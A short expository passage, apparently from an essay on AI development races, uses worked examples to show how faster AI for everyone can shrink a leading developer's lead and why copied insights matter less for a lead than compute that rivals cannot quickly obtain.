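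Faster AI for everyone can shrink a lead. If one developer needs 100 days to build a new capability and its rival needs 130, the first has the capability to itself for 30 days. If both work ten times as fast, that lead falls to three days. Suppose that in either case the leader needs ten days to put the capability to use, because it has to move equipment and persuade allies. The 30-day lead would then be long enough, but the three-day lead would not. The lead could grow instead if the new capability also sped up the leader's next project by more than its rival could match.

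Rivals may also be able to copy the leader's insights. If the core spends six months finding a better method, a rival that sees the result might reproduce it in a few weeks without repeating the thinking. A larger workforce is harder to copy because the rival would need to obtain the chips and power to run it. An insight is therefore most likely to produce a lasting lead if the developer can keep it secret or use it to gain something that rivals can't quickly build.
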